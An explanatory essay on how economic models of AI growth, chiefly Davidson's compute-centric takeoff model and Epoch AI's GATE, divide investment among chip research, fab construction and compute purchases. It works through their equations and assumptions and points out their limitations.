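# How economic models of AI growth divide investment between chip research, chip factories and computing power

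## Three ways to spend money on computing power

Economic models of AI growth are simulations that forecast both how much human work AI systems will take over and how fast the world economy will grow as they do. Many treat computing power as the main input to AI, so the modeler must decide how much money to invest in it each year and how to spend it. Davidson (2023) built one such model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The research group Epoch AI published another, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*), in 2025.

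A dollar can go into computing power in three ways. It can buy chips now. It can help build a chip factory, or fab, which adds to the supply of chips in later years. Or it can pay for research on chip design and manufacturing, so that all later chips do more computing per dollar.

Epoch AI's researchers price Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about $30,000 for roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that price, $30 billion buys a million H100s, which can perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations a year if they run at full speed the whole time. The $30 billion doesn't cover buildings, power or networking.

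The same money spent on a fab adds no computing power at first. *GATE* cites an estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, plans another fab in Tainan and expects production in the first half of 2028. Once production starts, a fab makes chips every year, but anyone who wants them still has to buy them.

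Research is harder to value because its payoff depends on how much people later spend on chips. Suppose, purely as an example, that $30 billion of research made every later chip 10 percent better per dollar. If the world then spent $300 billion on chips, the improvement would be worth $30 billion of extra hardware and the research would break even, ignoring the delay. If the world spent $3 trillion, the improvement would be worth ten times what the research cost. If it spent $100 billion, the improvement would be worth only a third of the cost. The payoff grows with spending because any number of people can use an idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of office computers: a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Spending on hardware also depends on how cheap research makes it, so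 a modeler can't sensibly set the two budgets separately.

### From dollars to output and back

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. Price-performance is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. Davidson writes it as FLOP/$, and *GATE* writes it as H.

People measure price-performance in several ways. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives operations per second per dollar of purchase price at a fixed numerical precision. Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, to compare chips that work at different precisions. On that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 through 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely rose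 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled per year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A buyer who waited from late 2023, when the H100 was the standard purchase, until late 2025, when Nvidia's GB300 was on sale, would have got nearly three times as much performance per dollar but gone two years without compute.

Algorithms improve as well. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. For the largest training run, Davidson breaks it into three factors:

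$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP/\$} \times \text{dollars spent on FLOP}$$

Doubling any one of these doubles the total. But a better algorithm can speed up every chip already in service, while a better chip design helps only people who buy new chips. *GATE* includes this difference in its equations. The difference puts hardware research at a disadvantage when the existing stock of chips is large and new purchases are small.

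A growth model needs these quantities because spending on compute produces labor. Larger training runs produce AI systems that can do more kinds of tasks. A developer trains a system once and can then copy it freely, but each copy needs compute to run, so more compute for running means more "digital workers" on each task. Their work raises gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Part of that output is reinvested in chips, fabs and research. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI describes this feedback loop as the core of the model. Price-performance determines how much compute each dollar spent on chips buys.

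### How research becomes cheaper chips

To put hardware research into the loop, a modeler needs some account of what research money buys. The usual one comes from semi-endogenous growth theory. "Endogenous" means that progress comes from research inside the model and does not simply arrive with the calendar. The "semi" is there because the long-run pace depends on how fast research input grows, and in Jones's simple version population growth fixes that from outside. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation, which Jones introduced in 1995, as

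$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{-\beta}\, I^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the level of the technology, which for hardware means price-performance. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of *A*. *I* is research input, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when a funder adds research at a given moment. Doubling research doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because teams duplicate one another's work. When λ is below 1, a crash program also achieves less than the same money spread over more years.

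The exponent β determines how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. Each time *A* doubles, the same research yields growth that is slower by a factor of 2 to the power β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones converts this into a β of about 0.2, which means that every doubling raises the research needed for the next one by about 15 percent. Over 21 doublings (about four decades, at one every two years), that compounds to a factor of about 18.

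For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the right side of the equation has to stay constant, so growth in research must exactly offset the rising difficulty. Writing *g* for a growth rate, this gives

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_I$$

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, meaning the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research input. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, chip technology doubles five times. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole, which gives a third of a doubling by the same formula. Chip research has had much higher returns, which is a reason to expect heavy spending on it in any model that optimizes investment.

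A bigger research budget speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose research input is already growing steadily and a funder permanently doubles it. Progress speeds up at first, but each gain makes the next one harder, and over some decades the growth rate returns to where it started. With returns of five, price-performance ends up 32 times higher than it would have been. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) restates the general result: research intensity changes long-run levels and the path toward them, but not the long-run growth rate. AI could loosen this limit. If AI raises output, and output pays for research, then growth in research input no longer has to depend on population growth. Jones allows that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas.

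The form of the equation is more trustworthy than the numbers researchers fit to it. Erdil and colleagues report that researchers often can't find any measure of research input that explains the data significantly better than assuming research has no effect. Spending is an especially unreliable measure, because doubling a budget may partly bid up the wages of the same researchers. Researchers also have to decide how broadly to define the field. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count grows much faster. For chips, the 18-fold figure concerns transistor density, which is not the same as computation per dollar. Modelers also disagree about how to measure *I*. *GATE* uses the current rate of spending, while Davidson uses all spending to date, which grows little at first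 when annual budgets jump. The same "returns of five" would mean different things in the two models for years after such a jump.

### A trend, a rule or a choice

The equation gives progress for a given research budget, so a model also needs a way to determine that budget. Modelers have done this in three ways. To see how they differ, suppose hardware research turns out to be half as productive as expected.

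Some models extrapolate a trend, as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" forecast did by extending the past improvement in FLOP/$ into the future. In such a model, chips improve over time regardless of research spending, so the modeler can account for a change in spending only by adjusting the trend by hand. That is a real defect if spending is about to change a great deal. If spending continues roughly as before, it may do little harm, since the trend already reflects the research that went into it.

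A spending rule is a path for spending that the modeler sets in advance, so spending doesn't change when chips improve more slowly. Jones uses the simplest kind, in which a fixed share of the population does research. In Davidson's model, spending on research and chips grows at set rates, which rise after a "wake-up" when investors recognize what AI could be worth. A spending rule lets the modeler work out what a larger research budget would achieve, but not whether anyone would want to pay for it. Davidson lists among the model's limitations that it leaves out investors' incentives and relies on "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes.

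In an optimizing model such as *GATE*, a simulated decision-maker responds to falling returns on research by shifting spending elsewhere, most likely toward chips or out of AI altogether. Budgets therefore respond to returns, but an error in the returns distorts both the effect of each research dollar and the number of dollars spent. A spending rule at least keeps the budget near something that has happened before. Davidson, for example, chose the growth rate for hardware research partly by looking at American defense and space research after the Second World War. Epoch AI itself recommends GATE for qualitative patterns and warns that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable.

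### The planner and the market

In *GATE*, a single imagined planner controls the whole world's output and divides it to maximize people's welfare over time. Each year's output can go to consumption, compute, hardware research, software research or ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner shifts money among the uses it funds until the last dollar spent on each adds equally to welfare, counting effects far into the future. *GATE* treats chips, fabs and data centers as one kind of investment, so the planner never decides separately how much to spend on fabs. The long time it takes to build a fab enters the model only as one reason that expanding compute quickly costs extra.

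Epoch AI's researchers use an imaginary planner to avoid guessing how competitive the markets for chips and AI will be. In the actual industry, one person rarely decides how to spend the $30 billion. Nvidia designs chips, TSMC builds fabs and cloud companies buy the finished hardware, and each company has its own shareholders and demand forecast.

A chip company has reason to spend less on research than the planner would. When it finds a better design, some of the benefit goes to its customers and to rivals who learn from it, but the company counts only what it can charge for, while the planner counts all of the benefit. Epoch AI's researchers concede that this gap could bias their results substantially upward, and they include an optional "research wedge" that makes the planner undervalue research the way a firm would.

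The model and the industry also differ in coordination. In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner knows the entire future path of automation and can start expanding capacity years ahead of need. TSMC has to ask other firms about future demand. *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company plans capacity jointly with its customers and its customers' customers. This is about as close to a planner as separate firms get, but it still falls short of foresight. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier, TSMC's chairman C.C. Wei told a news conference that demand had outstripped what the company could supply. A shortage alone doesn't prove that the market misallocated investment, since a planner who failed to foresee the boom would have faced the same construction delays.

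The three uses of money also overlap in real accounts. The price of a chip includes part of the maker's research and factory costs, so adding up chip purchases, factory spending and research budgets counts some dollars twice. The overlap varies by company. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what outside buyers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin, but values the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what their manufacturing partners charge.

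## 2020 to 2023: from extrapolated chip prices to fixed spending rules

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors forecast tried to predict when a developer could afford a training run large enough to produce AI that transforms the economy. Cheaper hardware was one of the trends that would make such a run affordable. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which fully documents the model that followed three years later, gives Cotra's central assumption as FLOP/$ doubling every 2.5 years until it approaches a maximum. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much computation after ten years, whether the world spends $100 billion or $10 trillion on chip research over the decade.

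Cotra treated spending on the largest training run as a separate trend, doubling every 2.5 years until it reaches 1 percent of US output and then growing 3 percent a year. Extrapolating the hardware trend amounts to assuming that research budgets keep growing at their usual pace, but Davidson expected them to grow faster. Davidson estimated that AI systems short of full human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. The world was investing only tens of billions a year in AI, so the old trend would probably be too slow once investors noticed the gap.

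Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 therefore made hardware progress depend on research. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which introduced a draft of the model, lists this as one of two major changes from Bio Anchors. The model runs in time steps, each starting with the effective compute in the largest training run, which determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. The model then updates software, FLOP/$ and spending for the next step. To update FLOP/$, Davidson needed an estimate of what research achieves and a rule for how much people spend on it.

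### What a doubling of research buys

Davidson used the same research equation as Jones. When λ is 1, adding up progress over time turns that equation into a simpler one:

$$A = c\,R^{\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

*R* is all the research done so far and *c* is a constant. Each time cumulative research doubles, price-performance doubles *r* times. To estimate *r*, Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative research over the same years. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these results:

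| Years covered | *r* | Growth of FLOP/$ | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These are continuous growth rates, as are all of Davidson's, so 28 percent means multiplying by *e*^0.28 each year.

Davidson chose 5.2, the figure for graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on. It corresponds to a β of 0.19, almost exactly Jones's 0.2. Davidson took the research spending from Bloom and colleagues, whose work is also the source of Jones's number, so the match isn't an independent check. The price data are also thin, since the first three rows use measurements of FLOP/$ from only three dates (1970, 2008 and 2018).

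The table somewhat favors the equation over a plain trend. Chip progress slowed after 2008, and so did the growth of research. If *r* had stayed constant, slower research growth would have cut progress from 61 percent to about 39 percent. It fell further, to 23 percent, so the equation accounts for a bit more than half of the slowdown. The rest may mean returns are falling. Davidson builds in a decline but ties it to physical limits, so *r* drops by a constant amount for each tenfold gain in FLOP/$ and reaches zero when no further gain is possible. If *r* were 2 and chips were a millionfold short of the limit, *r* would fall to 1 after a thousandfold improvement.

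Replacing the extrapolated trend slightly lowered the forecast for near-term progress. If research grows at 5 percent a year, FLOP/$ grows at 26 percent, compared with 28 percent in Bio Anchors. If research grows at 4 percent, FLOP/$ takes more than three years to double. Davidson's hardware forecast is faster than that of Bio Anchors only after wake-up, because budgets are larger and AI helps with the research.

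### Two growth rates from weak evidence

Davidson used a starting budget of about $80 billion, roughly what the whole semiconductor industry spent on research in 2022 and a little under 0.1 percent of GWP. Counting only research aimed specifically at AI chips would have given perhaps a few billion dollars, while counting research across all computing and electronics would have given about $400 billion. Davidson thought the narrow definition was more relevant in the short run, when designers can specialize existing technology for AI, and the broad one over decades. The choice affects how far spending can rise before it reaches its limit.

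Research spending had been growing at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. After wake-up it grows at 17 percent, which doubles it about every four years. Davidson meant this to be the pace the world could manage if it tried very hard, and would have been surprised by a figure below 8 percent or above 35 percent. The estimate drew on cases where research had expanded quickly. US defense research grew 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and civilian research grew 17 percent a year from 1950 to 1966. Space research grew 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, but from a small base. Among chip companies with fast-rising sales, Nvidia's research budget grew 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021, and the budget of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, grew 17 percent. Davidson also noted that the number of papers on COVID-19 rose almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020, which suggests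 that scientists can change fields quickly when they want to.

TSMC fits this pattern badly. Its research spending was growing only 4 to 5 percent a year, while the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the growth of its capital spending at 35 percent a year from 2018 to 2022. Faced with strong demand, TSMC, which makes the chips, put its extra money mostly into factories. Nvidia doesn't own chip factories, so its extra money had to go elsewhere. The split between research and production spending in an AI boom may depend a lot on which companies receive the revenue, and an industry-wide growth rate doesn't show that.

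Global spending on compute has its own rule. After wake-up it grows at 22 percent, doubling about every three years. Davidson drew on four kinds of evidence:

- Semiconductor revenue grew 6 percent a year from 2012 to 2020, and 18 percent a year at the end of that period.
- TSMC's revenue grew 14 percent a year from 2011 to 2021, and 29 percent a year from 2019.
- Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew 20 to 45 percent a year.
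- A fab takes two to five years to build. If the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one, it grows 14 to 35 percent a year.

Davidson took ranges of 15 to 30, 20 to 30 and 10 to 25 percent from the last three and averaged their midpoints to get 22 percent. Davidson left out the growth of semiconductor revenue because it seemed the least informative. The average may be too high. Wartime governments got much of their munitions growth by refitting existing factories, which won't work for advanced chips, and Davidson called the assumption about fab doubling times aggressive. But no one had ever tried to expand chip production with trillions of dollars at stake. Davidson described all these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", which seems fair.

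Both rates refer to real inputs. Davidson counts no growth in research if chip engineers' salaries double but companies hire nobody new, and doesn't count a rise in chip prices as more compute. Company accounts record both increases as higher spending, so actual budgets could grow faster than 17 percent without research growing any faster than it does in the model.

Together the two rates also determine how the world divides its money between research and chips. Compute spending grows five percentage points faster than research spending, so the ratio of research to compute spending falls by about 40 percent over ten years. This shift follows from two separate guesses about how fast research fields and factories can grow, not from a choice by anyone in the model.

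### Wake-up and the ceilings

In Davidson's best-guess settings, wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. Labor earns about half of a $100 trillion world economy, so 6 percent of tasks is worth roughly $3 trillion a year. The trigger depends only on what AI could do, so AI companies' profits don't affect it. Cheaper chips and better returns to research make wake-up come sooner because they allow larger training runs.

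Davidson assumed that compute spending stops rising as a share of gross world product (GWP) once it reaches 10 percent. He reasoned that wages make up about 60 percent of output and that AI might come to play a similar role to workers, but that compute's share would be well below 60 percent because AI has other costs and might generate less income than people do. The largest training run can use at most about a tenth of the world's compute, so spending on one run cannot exceed about 1 percent of GWP.

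For hardware research, the *Takeoff speeds report* sets the ceiling at 3 percent of GWP, or about $2.5 trillion, while the summary sets it at 1 percent. The higher figure comes from a calculation with two mistakes. Davidson treated semiconductor revenue ($550 billion) as six times research spending ($70 billion), when it is nearly eight times. The calculation also assumes that revenue grows to $30 trillion, which matches a ceiling on compute spending of 30 percent of GWP, but the model uses 10 percent. Dividing 10 percent of GWP by eight gives a research ceiling of about 1.3 percent, close to the summary's figure. Chip companies' spending since then is the best test of whether even 1 percent is plausible.

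If gross world product (GWP) grows 3 percent a year, a budget that starts just under 0.1 percent of GWP and grows 17 percent a year takes about 17 years to reach the 1 percent ceiling. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI goes from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about five years. Over a period that short, the budget's growth rate probably matters more than the ceiling.

### Why a bigger budget takes years to show

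Price-performance depends on cumulative research, which responds slowly when annual budgets change. Suppose annual spending has grown at 5 percent for a long time. Cumulative research then equals 20 times the current annual budget and also grows at 5 percent. At wake-up, annual spending starts to grow at 17 percent. After *t* years, cumulative research grows at

$$g_R(t)=\frac{0.05\,e^{0.17t}}{0.706+0.294\,e^{0.17t}}$$

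The denominator is cumulative research relative to its level at wake-up. The formula gives 5 percent at first, 8.4 percent after five years and 10.5 percent after eight. It gets close to 17 percent only after decades.

Multiplying by 5.2 gives the growth of FLOP/$. Chip price-performance initially doubles every 2.7 years. The doubling time falls to 1.6 years after five years and 1.3 years after eight. It eventually reaches about nine months, but too late to contribute to a five-year takeoff.

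Davidson found this forecast "a little slow" and considered a quick jump that at least doubles the research budget. The table compares three responses to wake-up with a budget that keeps growing at 5 percent. Every case starts from $80 billion and holds *r* at 5.2.

| | Growth rises to 17% | Budget doubles, then grows 5% | Budget doubles, then grows 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/$ growth at the start | 26% | 52% | 52% |
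| FLOP/$ growth after 5 years | 44% | 43% | 68% |
| FLOP/$ growth after 8 years | 55% | 39% | 75% |
| FLOP/$ after 8 years, relative to no change | 3.1 times | 4.4 times | 22 times |
| Extra research spending over 8 years | $0.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

Doubling spending once, with no faster growth afterward, leaves chips further ahead after eight years than switching to 17 percent growth does, because the extra money arrives early and speeds progress in every later year. The timing of spending therefore matters a good deal, and the timing in Davidson's rule delays progress the most.

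The jump would probably help less in practice than it does here. Davidson doubted that the field could absorb so much money at once. Davidson's rough best guess for λ, which allows for duplicated work, was two-thirds. At that value, doubling the budget speeds up progress by 59 percent instead of 100, and FLOP/$ starts growing at 41 percent instead of 52. Duplication also slows the gradual path. To fit the historical data at this λ, *r* has to rise to 7.8. The eventual growth rate stays the same, but FLOP/$ growth after eight years is 45 percent instead of 55.

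### People, equipment and AI in the lab

Larger budgets are only part of the research input. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of the model, has one equation for the production of goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines equipment, human labor and effective compute. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified version for hardware research:

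$$I = K^{0.3}\, L^{0.7(1-f)}\, C^{0.7f}$$

*K* is equipment such as laboratories and test machinery, *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the share of cognitive tasks that AI performs. At first *f* is close to zero, and people do nearly all the cognitive tasks. When *f* reaches 1, AI does all of them, but the weight on equipment stays at 0.3. Davidson based that weight on data about research in general, not chip research.

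After wake-up, fixed rules make people and equipment grow at 17 percent a year and quickly raise the share of the world's effective compute that goes to research. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year (multiplying by about 2.7), AI adds 0.7 × *f* × 100 percent to the growth of research input. At *f* = 0.25, AI adds 17.5 percent, about as much as rising budgets do. In the full model, AI's contribution reaches that of rising budgets somewhat later, because tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest.

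Near the end of the takeoff, AI contributes much more than the budget does. In the median results from 10,000 runs with varied settings, FLOP/$ doubles in 3.1 years when full automation is ten years away, 2.7 years when it is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.3 years when it is one year away. A 17 percent growth rule could not produce this speedup on its own.

This complicates the choice between chips and research, because the 17 percent rate covers people and equipment but not AI's work, which runs on chips already bought. In the later stages of a run, buying chips therefore also pays for hardware research, and most of the research effort falls outside the research budget.

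### Factories without a factory budget

Davidson splits the growth of computing power into more chips, which come from more and larger fabs, and better chips, which come from research. The model counts the first as dollars spent on FLOP and the second as FLOP/$. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls this a "bold assumption". It requires the price of a chip to stay constant over time, so that doubling the spending doubles the number of chips. It also requires the two kinds of growth to be clearly separate, but a new fab with a more advanced process contributes to both.

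The world's stock of computing power then grows by a simple rule:

$$\text{compute next year} = \text{compute this year} + \text{GWP} \times \text{share spent on compute} \times \text{FLOP/\$}$$

This equation has no term for fabs. The time it takes to build one affects the stock only through the 22 percent growth rate, which the munitions figures and TSMC's revenue also influenced. To estimate the effect of governments paying for twice as many fabs, a user can only raise the growth rate and guess by how much. Davidson's report mentions as background that the semiconductor industry was investing roughly $130 billion a year in plants and equipment, but the model doesn't include this figure.

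Fabs are also the reason for an optional delay between designing a better chip and producing it, since manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build a fab first. The delay postpones the benefits of hardware research but not those of software research, which apply to existing chips immediately. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the time needed to build fabs among the factors that might slow hardware progress once AI has automated all cognitive work.

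Davidson assumed that AI would help build fabs no more than it helps the rest of the economy. If AI raises the growth of gross world product from 3 to 5 percent, growth in compute spending also rises by two points, from 22 to 24 percent. AI workers in the model concentrate on chip design and software, not factory construction. Davidson called this conservative, since a world short of chips would probably direct AI toward making more of them. The assumption tilts the model toward better chips rather than more chips, regardless of which is the better investment. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the later model GATE, Greenblatt judged that it better represents how AI revenue turns into new fabs.

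### Why Davidson left investors out

Davidson didn't model investors' incentives, mainly because he expected supply to matter more than willingness to pay. Nvidia's data center business earned about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, so a buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips couldn't have found them at any reasonable price. Similarly, a funder can't double the number of good chip researchers in a month. If everyone wants to expand as fast as possible, a forecaster only needs to know how fast they can expand. Davidson mentions that the money might come from AI companies' revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but models neither in detail.

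That is a reasonable argument about the total, at least for the first years after wake-up. It assumes that investors want the maximum for as long as the rule applies, but they might not if competition kept AI companies from earning much of the value they create. The argument is weaker for the division between research and chips, because the maximum growth rates, 17 percent for research and 22 percent for chip production, don't determine whether both should grow that fast.

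A fixed spending rule makes it easy to see what each assumption contributes. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where visitors can change the model's inputs and see the results. If a visitor halves the returns to hardware research, FLOP/$ grows more slowly, which delays both wake-up and AI's help with the research. But after wake-up the human research budget still grows at 17 percent, so the result leaves out how investors would react to the lower returns. They would probably either cut research spending or raise it to compensate, and the model can't be used to predict which.

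The 10,000 varied runs don't fill this gap, because they mostly change how much the world spends in total and seldom test a shift from one use to another. Davidson linked the growth rates so that a run with fast growth in software research tends to have fast growth in hardware research and compute as well. That is sensible if general enthusiasm for AI drives all three.

This may not have mattered much for Davidson's purpose. Davidson ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed, and neither the growth of hardware research spending nor the returns to it was in the top seven. The compute needed to train fully capable AI came first. The list also included software returns and the penalty for doing research in parallel, which affects hardware too. A model can give a fairly robust estimate of how long takeoff lasts and still be a poor guide to how much to spend on chip research.

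Davidson weighed research against chips once, in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*. He argued that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on compute for a training run should be willing to spend $500 billion on research that doubles FLOP/$. The fitted equation makes the case look even stronger, because with an $80 billion budget and 20 years' worth of accumulated research, the next doubling would cost only about $230 billion, though it would take time to arrive. Davidson used the comparison to justify a high growth rate for research, but in the Full Takeoff Model a trillion-dollar training run doesn't increase the research budget. GATE's planner later made such comparisons within the model.

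## 2025: GATE lets a planner choose the budget

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025. Its "planner" is an optimizer that searches for the spending plan that gives people the highest welfare over time, and the forecast follows from that plan. Unlike Davidson's model, GATE has no wake-up, no preset growth rates for spending and no cap on the share of world output that can go to AI.

Each year, the plan divides world output among its possible uses and the available compute between training AI systems and running them.

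### What the planner maximizes

Epoch AI measures welfare with a standard formula from growth economics:

$$\max \int_0^\infty e^{-(\delta-g_L)t}\;\frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\;dt$$

Here *c* is consumption per person. The fraction converts consumption into welfare, and η determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar to 37 percent of what it was. The term in front discounts the future at δ = 5 percent a year, but population growth *g*<sub>L</sub> of 0.25 percent offsets part of this because more people will be around to benefit. Welfare 20 years from now counts for about 39 percent as much as welfare today.

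The plan has to fit within world output *Y*, which starts at $110 trillion a year:

$$L\,c + I_K + I_Q + I_H + I_S \le Y$$

*L* is the number of people, so the first term is total consumption. The other terms are spending on ordinary capital, compute, hardware research and software research. The planner controls the whole world, so it has nobody to borrow from, and an extra dollar for hardware research has to come from one of the other four uses. Similarly, training and running AI together can't use more compute than the stock provides.

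AI doesn't appear in the welfare formula, so compute is valuable to the planner only because it eventually raises output. By default, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and training has to reach about 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP before it can do more. Each further tenfold increase automates roughly another 15 percent of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Extra computation while a system runs can replace some training, and by default it can substitute for a roughly 300-fold increase in training compute. Even so, the largest training run has to grow more than 200-fold from its starting size of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before AI can do any new tasks, so most early spending on compute is meant to raise output in later years.

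### Better chips and more chips

GATE's equation for hardware progress is Jones's research equation with a ceiling added:

$$\frac{1}{H}\frac{dH}{dt} = \theta_H\,H^{-\phi_H}\,I_H^{\lambda_H}\times\frac{\log H^{\max}-\log H}{\log H^{\max}-\log H(0)}$$

The exponent φ<sub>H</sub> corresponds to Jones's β, so a larger value means that progress becomes harder more quickly. Davidson tracked laboratories, human researchers and AI researchers separately, but research input in GATE is just this year's spending in dollars. AI can speed up chip research in GATE only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more.

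The last factor starts at 1 and, like Davidson's *r*, falls to zero at the physical limit. Epoch AI sets *H* to 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar at the start and the maximum to 10²³. That leaves room for five tenfold improvements, each of which lowers the factor by 0.2. After a thousandfold improvement, chips progress at 40 percent of the speed the rest of the equation would give.

The maximum is probably ten times too high. Epoch AI calculated it from an estimate that processors could at best perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, assuming that electricity falls to a cent per kilowatt-hour and spreading the cost over ten years. That estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic, but the starting value comes from the H100's speed at 16 bits, which takes more energy per operation. Epoch AI's own conversion gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, which puts the maximum near 10²². Chips would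 then have four tenfold improvements left, and progress would slow sooner. The mistake is well within the factor of 100 that Epoch AI allows for error in either direction, but it tilts the default toward hardware research.

The stock of physical compute, *Q*, changes as the planner buys chips and old ones wear out:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = I_q\,H - 0.3\,Q$$

*I*<sub>q</sub> is the value of new chips at their normal price, and 0.3 is the share of the stock lost each year. Effective compute is *Q* times software efficiency *S*. (A further limit, on the heat that computers can give off, starts to matter only at around 10³⁸ operations a year, ten billion times the starting level.)

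In these equations *S* multiplies the whole stock, while *H* multiplies only new purchases. If purchases only replace the chips that wear out, and adjustment costs are ignored, a 10 percent improvement in software raises effective compute by 10 percent immediately, while the same improvement in hardware raises it by 2.6 percent after one year and 7.8 percent after five. Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called this distinction critical. Davidson's equation for the stock already included it, because a better FLOP/$ applied only to that year's spending, though Golub believed that nobody had modeled it before. Unlike the budgets in GATE, Davidson's couldn't change in response to the difference.

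### The cost of expanding quickly

The planner usually pays more than the normal price. To add chips worth *I*<sub>q</sub>, it has to spend

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\,a_Q\,H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a_Q\,I_q\,H}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

The ratio *I*<sub>q</sub>*H*/*Q* is the compute added in a year relative to the compute already installed. The timescale *a*<sub>Q</sub> is 2 years, and the exponent χ is 4. A higher value of either makes rapid expansion more expensive. With those defaults the equation gives:

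| Compute added in a year, relative to the stock | Net growth of the stock | Average cost, relative to normal price | Cost of the last unit, relative to normal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 |

Doubling the rate of purchases from 50 to 100 percent of the stock raises spending more than fivefold. The second row is odd because replacing worn-out chips costs more than twice the normal price, even though it requires no expansion. The formula adds a premium to all purchases, including those that existing factories could easily supply.

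Epoch AI based the timescale on fab construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years, from a study of 635 projects between 1990 and 2020. The exponent has much less support. GATE uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that chips are harder to scale because they need specialized lithography machines, packaging and chemicals, so they allow values from 3 to 5 for chips. Golub asked them to explain the reasoning behind the formula for ordinary capital, which they had used for comparison.

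The documentation also overstates adjustment costs in its own example. In the example, a planner spends an amount equal to the value of the existing stock in one year, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year. The documentation puts the loss at about 70 percent, but under the formula about 27 percent of the money is lost and 73 percent becomes capital. With the defaults for compute, the loss would be 63 percent.

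### Fabs are missing

*GATE* counts fabs as part of compute investment, so the model has no separate stock of fabs or budget for them. Ordinary capital can't include them either, because it helps produce goods and services but doesn't affect the supply of chips. Fabs can therefore influence the results only through the two numbers in the adjustment-cost formula.

GATE's single cost curve is simple and reflects that the world can't multiply its chip supply quickly, but it leaves out that fabs keep working after the rush that led to their construction. Suppose the planner adds as much compute in one year as the world already has, at ten times the normal price. In reality, some of that premium would pay for fabs, so the price should fall close to normal if the planner buys the same amount again a year later. In GATE it falls only to about 4.6 times normal, and only because the installed stock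 is larger. The planner can prepare for a boom by buying chips early but not by building fabs early, even though chips bought five years before the boom will mostly have worn out when it arrives and a fab will still be working.

The formula also measures expansion in operations rather than chips. If research doubles price-performance, each chip does twice as much, and the same fabs may be able to supply twice as much compute. GATE treats this like any other expansion. If a planner's spending added 50 percent to the stock each year before the doubling, the same spending adds 68 percent afterward. It should add 100 percent if the new design needs no new fabs. The gap closes over some years as the stock grows. Until then, GATE understates the value of better chips when they would help most, which is when factories are full.

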